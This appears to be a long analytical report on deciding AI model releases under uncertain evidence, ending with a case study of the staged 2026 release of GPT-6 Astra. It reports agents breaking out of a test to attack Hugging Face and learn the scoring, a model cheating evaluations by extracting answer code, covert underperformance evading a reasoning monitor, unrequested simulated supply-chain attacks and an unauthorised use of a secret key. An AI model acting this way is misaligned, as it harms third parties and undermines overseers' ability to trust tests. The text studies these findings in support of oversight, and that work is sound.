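The horizon is reliable only if past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Safe driving in summer is little evidence of safety in winter, and a single test car can't visit every region where the fleet will operate. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, make the same point about software that lands simulated aircraft, since a controller tested in one wind pattern may be much less reliable in another. They propose a gate at which testers approve the controller, reject it or continue testing.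 If every success rate was equally likely at the start, ten safe landings out of ten give only a 43% chance that the true rate is above 95%, while 200 out of 200 make it nearly certain.

Trips also have to be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how an assessor's doubt about this affects the guaranteed confidence. It rises with each success at first, but eventually falls towards zero even if every trip succeeds. In the worst case, a very long run without failures looks more like an unsafe system in a long spell of easy conditions than a safe system. If the assessor has little doubt about independence, the fall comes late, so a planner can still use moderate amounts of evidence.

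The horizon is proportional to the share of accidents that are noticed. If only one accident in ten is noticed, ten trips without a reported accident provide about as much evidence as one trip without any accident. At p = 0.92 and 95% confidence, this reduces the horizon from 5 times past operation to 0.5 times.

A record can also include a failure without its type. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The missing detail makes no difference until something fails. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type may need a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who doesn't. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes is enough. The assessor with the less detailed record therefore ends up more confident, when they should be less confident.

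In the simple form of the rule, one accident reduces confidence to zero because it disproves the claim that there was no dangerous fault. That response is sensible in the first months, but even a car that exactly meets its target has a 10% chance of an accident by the time it has covered a tenth of the average distance between accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative inference to records that include a few failures, so a planner could switch to its method as the fleet grows.

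### Reusing evidence after a change

When conditions change, developers often either keep all the old evidence or throw it all away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something in between. In their example, an unchanged self-driving vehicle stays in the same city as winter turns to summer. The share of dangerous driving situations falls from 14% to 9%, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. For each season, the assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

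Suppose the assessor must support the claim that the driving system fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the reported minimum confidence in that claim is 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter runs. The winter runs therefore replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it doesn't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

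These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper omits its proof, and one prior that meets the paper's stated conditions gives a lower confidence than the reported minimum. That prior assigns probability 0.8 to a summer failure rate of one in 10,000 and probability 0.2 to a rate just over one in 1,000, and with it 200 clean situations raise confidence only to 0.827. The paper is still right that old evidence keeps some value if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse.

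Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the vehicle itself, such as software updates, for future work. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the period between significant updates.

### Why AI releases are harder

Developers often replace AI models, sometimes before the old one has built up much of a record. A developer who wants to apply the old model's record to the new one must believe that the new one is no worse. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also be more useful to a criminal, so the old record could support a claim about accidents but not one about misuse.

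Early users are seldom a fair sample. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, for example, and businesses use a model differently from the general public. Users also change their behaviour as they learn what a model can do, and they learn from each other, so their attempts are not independent. Once someone publishes a way round a model's safeguards, thousands of people can try it within hours.

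Some of those people want to cause harm, and they don't report their successes. If a fraud or cyberattack is discovered months later, investigators may never connect it to the model. The developer then has a clean record partly because harm went unnoticed, and the true horizon may be a small fraction of the calculated one. An attacker who has found a weakness may also save it for a valuable target, as the Chinese army disappeared from view in November 1950 before its main attack.

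For deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to count serious attempts than uses. Suppose a trial involves a million uses, of which 20 were skilled attempts to do harm, and all 20 failed. A next stage of four million uses is within a horizon of five times past operation. But if opening the model to the public brings 1,000 skilled attempts, that is fifty times as many as the trial tested. The developer could run more attempts itself before widening access, though its testers may not think of everything that outsiders will.

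The rule also assumes that the developer can stop after a bad result. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't take back published weights, so a stage that publishes the weights includes all future use of them. As k grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence falls back to p. If a developer is 92% sure that a model has no dangerous fault, a year of hosted service without a bad result can't raise the guaranteed confidence to 95% for publishing the weights, unless that year's use was large compared with all the use to come.

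## Estimating an AI model's capability before release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks, and stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches one. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI can't test this directly without helping novices make weapons, so it has to infer the answer from exercises that resemble parts of the weapon-making process.

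The developer first describes how a harm could happen and picks tasks that someone would have to complete to cause it. Testers then get the model to do as well as it can on those tasks and compare its score with a threshold chosen beforehand. Finally, the developer allows for what the tests may have missed and for changes after release, when users will connect the model to new tools.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model of late 2025, was fairly easy to assess. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or spread copies of itself without permission. It estimated that the new model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend,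 and OpenAI had changed nothing in the model's design or training that would affect these risks, so METR called it a low-risk step. Automating a research laboratory would presumably require completing tasks much longer than six hours, so even a large measurement error would not have changed the conclusion.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that passes a hard test has the ability being tested, unless it cheated or had seen the answers. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did on a test and what it can do with better tools, prompting or effort.

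Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous skill. A model without the skill fails the test 98% of the time. How much a failure proves depends on how often a model with the skill would also fail:

| Quality of elicitation | Chance that a skilled model fails | P(skilled) after a failure | P(skilled) after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
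| Good | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Better elicitation hardly changes how to interpret a pass on a capability test, but it makes a failure much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. A developer who wants to claim that a model is below a threshold therefore has to show how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability.

Developers can't test a model in every way it might be used. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and the other systems it works with. Most of these are still unknown when the developer runs its tests. The gap between the model's estimated and actual capabilities can therefore widen after release without any change to the model.

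Safeguards can also lower a score. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic work tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered both models' scores, and Astra would lead if the three fields where the filters intervened were left out. The filtered score is the relevant one for a customer, but it is too low for a developer who needs to know what the model could do if someone stole it or got round the filters.

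Tests also stop being hard enough as models improve. Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. If a model solves nearly every task, the result sets only a lower bound on its ability. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction.

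Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, or behave better than it would elsewhere. Testers who see a weak or harmless performance then face the same difficulty as the Americans during the lull in Korea, because a model that is hiding something would look the same as one that is not. Such behaviour weakens the evidence whether or not the model "intends" it.

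### METR's time horizon

METR expresses its main result as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026, one of the measure's designers at METR reminded readers that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

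P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the capability curve of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work and someone who fears a single lucky attack should look at different numbers.

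Until March 2026, the calculation mistakenly included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

The same METR post tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. The results for Opus 4.6 were:

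| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks make the model look less capable, which seems absurd. This happens because the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrains the right-hand end of the curve. When Opus 4.6 fails a few trivial tasks, the fitted curve flattens to account for them, which moves the 50% point to the right.

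Adjusting for errors in task lengths also lowers the horizon, because the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR often has only one or two people's times for a task, or a researcher's guess, and it estimates that 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

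All five figures lie within METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. Outside critics also object to the tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that a laboratory could train for them because their topics were public. It is somewhat reassuring that METR got similar 50% horizons for most models with and without the published tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on them. Both objections are fair, but they apply more to the exact number of hours than to the finding that newer models complete much longer tasks than older ones.

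#### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden checks, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

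| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The first row uses METR's normal method, which probably understates the model's skill, because when the model cheats, we don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval extends to nearly six working years. The last row counts problems the model avoided as solved, though someone worried about cyberattacks might consider breaking into the scoring system a relevant skill in itself.

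METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, neither of which suggested a leap beyond existing models. Relying on a prior is sensible when a measurement fails, but a prior based on the trend is least useful for detecting a break in the trend, which is what a threshold test is meant to find.

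METR also had better access than an ordinary customer, including a version of the model it calls "railfree", which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on its confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of them.

### Measurements from late 2026

In January METR noted that its suite contained few tasks the newest models could not do, and it began planning harder ones. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities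 continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker where success takes judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

OpenAI has meanwhile counted how often its coding agents complete real research tasks for its own staff. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives these success rates:

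| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas METR had estimated with its standard method that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing 11-hour tasks. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

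Fitting METR's curve to the two rows gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in autumn, so it doubled roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, since each date has only two data points and 13 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also warns that staff may have handed over different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, as seems likely, the figures understate the progress.

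The rough result agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real tasks AI can handle, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The low workplace figure is a better guide to how much ordinary work the model will do, but a developer can't simply use it in place of the high benchmark figure. An attacker can choose tasks that suit the model, try many times and discard the failures, so the benchmark figure may be closer to what the model can do for an attacker.

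### A trend revised twice

A developer also needs to know how fast capability is growing, because engineers have to start building safeguards now for a model that will be finished next spring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends.

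The length of the tasks models can handle grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. A bank that wanted new defences in place before models could handle tasks eight times as long would have had 24 months under the first estimate and about 14 under the second.

The new models all landed above the corrected trend. If the only error had been a wrong number, they should have landed on both sides of it. Growth may be speeding up, in which case any fixed doubling time will soon be too long. Or one generation of models may have jumped ahead, and later ones will return to the trend. A few models are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a planner who has already corrected once in the same direction should take the first seriously.

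METR's general software measure has a similar history. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 revision, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer expand one type of training so quickly.

Such revisions can come from changes in how models are measured as well as from changes in the models. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). By April 2026, METR had changed its tasks and corrected its method, and Lee put the same model's time horizon at about 3 hours.

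### The record of forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. They expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached 50%. On a broad knowledge test, they expected 57% and the actual score was 68%. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress was slower than predicted on only one benchmark, which tested how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

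The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar over a longer period. In 2022 its panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

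People who measure AI capabilities have also underestimated them. A METR employee published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and wrote a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

Forecasts have also been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described extremely rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate it then raised to about 75%. At the first rate, a development expected after two years would take a little over three years, and at the second, two years and eight months. In mid-2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* noted that the best score on a popular coding benchmark was 75% in a month when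 the scenario required 85%.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, though it came far closer than most expert panels would have. Anyone who had planned around its dates would have been ready too early. The forecasters who guessed too low relied mostly on general judgement about what seemed plausible, while *AI 2027* assumed that fast growth would become faster still. So far, progress has fallen between their forecasts, at least on benchmarks.

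#### Do the revisions look like underreaction?

Forecasters who underreact to news keep revising in the same direction, and several of these series do poorly on this test, which comes from Nordhaus. Sarma and colleagues report that in large surveys of AI researchers, between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents who had weighed the earlier evidence properly would rarely need to revise by 48 years after one year's news, although that year did include ChatGPT. Question wording alone can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

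METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that its use of its own AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Its author, who was not surprised, thinks that anyone who made a large revision had been wrong beforehand. This is too strict, because a rational forecaster who sees confidential data for the first time may have to revise a lot. Better evidence that forecasters had underreacted is that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

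Underreaction seems likely for expert panels, but it is much less clear for people who extrapolate trends. Their estimates have moved in both directions, as the regraded *AI 2027* and METR's downward correction show. Nobody can run a proper statistical test yet, because few long-range AI forecasts have resolved, and those that have mostly depend on the same handful of models, so one surprise in early 2026 would have affected all of them.

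A forecaster could give more weight to a faster trend before it is fully established, and record what result would show that growth had slowed. Applying a fixed correction to every forecast, such as doubling it on the assumption that experts are always too low, would be a poor response because it would have made *AI 2027* worse.

### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

Because these measurements are so uncertain, developers have chosen to apply the stronger safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, instead of waiting for proof.

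When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it still added filters aimed at such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. It did not apply these measures to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

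In July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to a higher level, saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra.

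Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, because no test can reduce a probability to zero. A developer needs to decide how much doubt is too much, and that depends on the stakes. Suppose the safeguards cost 2, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do 40 more harm than releasing it with them. The developer should use them if

40p > 2

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. The break-even point is 5%. In the earlier example, a failed test with poor elicitation left p at 15%, so the developer should still add the safeguards. A failed test with good elicitation left it at 2%, so the developer can do without them.

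#### What false alarms cost

The number 2 in that calculation includes more than engineers' time. Filters block some biologists and security staff doing legitimate work, and an attacker's question often resembles a defender's. The filters moved Astra from first place to third on GDPx, whose tasks were meant to represent useful work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to looser filters. A cautious developer may therefore lose customers to a less cautious one without making anyone safer.

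Repeated false alarms can also make people take the designation less seriously. If every new model is labelled "possibly dangerous", a government can't tell from the label which one deserves its attention.

Even so, precaution is on balance the better choice for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, provided the safeguards stay narrow. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon if later tests show the filter isn't needed, but it can't undo an attack. The case for precaution is weaker when the measures are broad or hard to reverse, such as keeping a useful defensive tool from hospitals for a year.

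#### Whether the rule hides weak measurement

Critics worry that a developer that says "we can't rule it out" can avoid explaining what it did measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' test reports mostly don't support their claims. He mainly criticized claims that a model is *not* dangerous, which poor elicitation undermines most. But a precautionary designation can be just as hard to check, because the developer never has to say which result would have cleared the model.

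The worked example supports part of this criticism. With poor elicitation, the developer adds the safeguards whether the model passes or fails. Good elicitation would save the developer about 0.8 on average by sometimes showing that the safeguards are unnecessary. But if the safeguards cost only 0.5, the break-even point drops to 1.25%, and even the good test can't change the decision. A company with cheap safeguards therefore has little reason to pay for better measurement. The public still has reason to pay for it, because the next threshold may require something much more expensive than a filter.

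Precaution must also apply to claims that a threshold has not been reached. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to check. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that after 11 weeks, METR's best guess for the speed-up as of October was a factor of two, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

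A best guess exactly at the threshold can't rule out that Anthropic has crossed it. One could argue that it hasn't, because METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, the part due to AI takes it only to 1.8. The estimate covers easily measured tasks, and the pace may have risen after August. But a company that acts when in doubt should not need to settle whether the figure is 1.8 or 2 to decide whether to protect its models.

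Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Some of the redacted material may be commercially sensitive, but before the next test the company could still publish the highest speed-up it would count as clearly below the threshold and the quality of evidence it would require. Readers could then tell a cautious decision from a failed measurement.

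## The staged release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra depended on estimates of how well the model could break into computer systems and how it would behave, particularly whether it would stick to its assigned task. In less than four weeks in August 2026, OpenAI raised its estimate of the model's hacking ability to the top level of its scale. People still disagree about how Astra would behave, because tests of its behaviour gave contradictory results.

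| Date in 2026 | New evidence | Estimate | Already committed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI agents broke out of a test | Test environments don't reliably contain agents | Astra is in training | Pause some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Early test results for Astra | Critical cyber capability is possible | Staff are using Astra internally | Pause internal work that lacks stricter controls |
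| 28 August | New controls on training | The controls are good enough | A large run for later versions is on hold | Restart the run |
| 1–3 September | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Astra is Critical, but better behaved than its predecessor | OpenAI has promised a release soon | Release it with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet | The controls were not good enough | Astra is on public sale | Pause training of the most capable models |
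| Late September | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | It doesn't stay within its task reliably enough | A release is planned for October | Don't release it |
| 17 November | Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | Behaviour is similar to Astra's, but harder to monitor | Astra is on public sale | Release it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into its systems while taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out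 how the test was scored.

Astra was not involved in the incident. The incident disproved the assumption that a test environment would contain the agents, and every later stage of Astra's development depended on that assumption. The agents' skill was less surprising, because OpenAI had treated its newest models as High in cybersecurity since February.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work but held back larger runs for later versions of Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) made the pause public in TIME on 18 August.

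Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. But developers often switch off such safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a model can be most dangerous during testing.

### From High to Critical

On the evening of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Because of this precautionary designation, OpenAI had to stop any of its own work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

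By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical outright. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

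OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, giving it a goal but no hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release too, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

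*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, supports the finding of a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's result doesn't refute OpenAI's, because failed attempts are weaker evidence than a working attack on the official release of a browser. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests covered two. OpenAI's designation therefore goes slightly beyond its published evidence, but in the cautious direction.

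On 28 August, four days before the designation, OpenAI restarted the large run it had been holding back. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it had set them itself, and no outside body confirmed at the time that it had met them. The restart may have been a more important gate than the release, because it committed OpenAI to building the next, stronger model.

### The release on 3 September

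OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical. A limited set of organisations got it first, with ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers to follow "over the coming days", according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days of trouble-free use by those organisations would give a very short confidence horizon for release to the public. OpenAI also reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. Such restrictions on use probably did more to limit the risk than the order of release did.

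OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that Astra was better protected and better behaved than the model it replaced. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to all external uses in which Astra operates tools. Defenders could also benefit from a model that finds flaws before criminals do.

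But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked caught less than 11% of the cases. It caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

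OpenAI had no evidence that Astra does this without instructions. The finding weakens the conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology, because that conclusion is based on low scores and assumes that Astra was trying. It doesn't affect the Critical rating in cybersecurity, which is based on successes.

### Two tests with opposite results

After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a nearly impossible hacking exercise would attack the surrounding test environment instead. It used the hardest problems from the exercise set involved in the break-in and planted an easier route to the answer in a nearby system that was not the assigned target. Astra never attacked that system, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

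The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation. It gave Astra a difficult security exercise that earlier attempts had supposedly failed, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Open-source software projects were forbidden targets, and AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim by tampering with software the victim relies on. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody outside could be harmed.

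On 28 September AISI published its full results. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the rates at which the model completed attacks that nobody had asked it to carry out. Neither test used OpenAI's normal cyber safeguards.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A planted system beside the exercise | Software projects on a simulated internet |
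| What counts | A substantial attack on the planted system | A completed supply-chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. One reason may be that the models had different opportunities to misbehave in each. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of its test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned not to tamper with the system running a test without learning that the same rule applies to a stranger's software project.

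Skill may also explain part of the gap, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks. Suppose two models each start such an attack in 40% of runs. If the first completes three-quarters of its attacks and the second completes one-sixth, their scores would be 30% and about 7%. A more capable model can therefore score worse on this measure without being more willing to attack, although its victims would still suffer more attacks.

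Astra's reasoning also often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in AISI's simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about its behavior in the real world. AISI acknowledges this but adds that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds.

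The same suspicion could have improved Astra's behaviour in OpenAI's test, which would weaken that result instead. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found mentions of being tested in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

#### Combining the results

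The 0% and 29.2% rates each describe one artificial situation, so it makes more sense to ask what both imply about a broader claim than to average them. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Astra respects limits everywhere ("reliable") or only in some kinds of situation ("patchy"). A reliable model would make no attempts in OpenAI's test, while a patchy one would have an even chance of making none. Seeing no attempts therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that Astra is reliable from 0.5 to 0.67.

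AISI's result might have a probability of 0.05 if Astra is reliable and 0.5 if it is patchy. That ratio of one tenth lowers the probability that Astra is reliable from 0.67 to 0.17. Someone who thinks a reliable model could well attack targets it recognises as fake might use 0.25 instead of 0.05. The ratio would then be one half and the probability would return to 0.5, so even on this generous reading, the two tests together give no reason to think Astra more reliable than before.

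AISI's earlier results, which OpenAI printed in the system card, are more useful to a customer. Astra acted out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A customer who wants Astra to leave something alone should therefore say so rather than count on the model to infer it.

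#### The dispute over ordinary work

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret key without permission and used the key to read messages.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that counts of flags from everyday tasks can't support broad claims about a model's alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions). This is a fair objection to the launch announcement, which called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". The counts better support the narrower claim that Astra causes fewer problems than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own offices.

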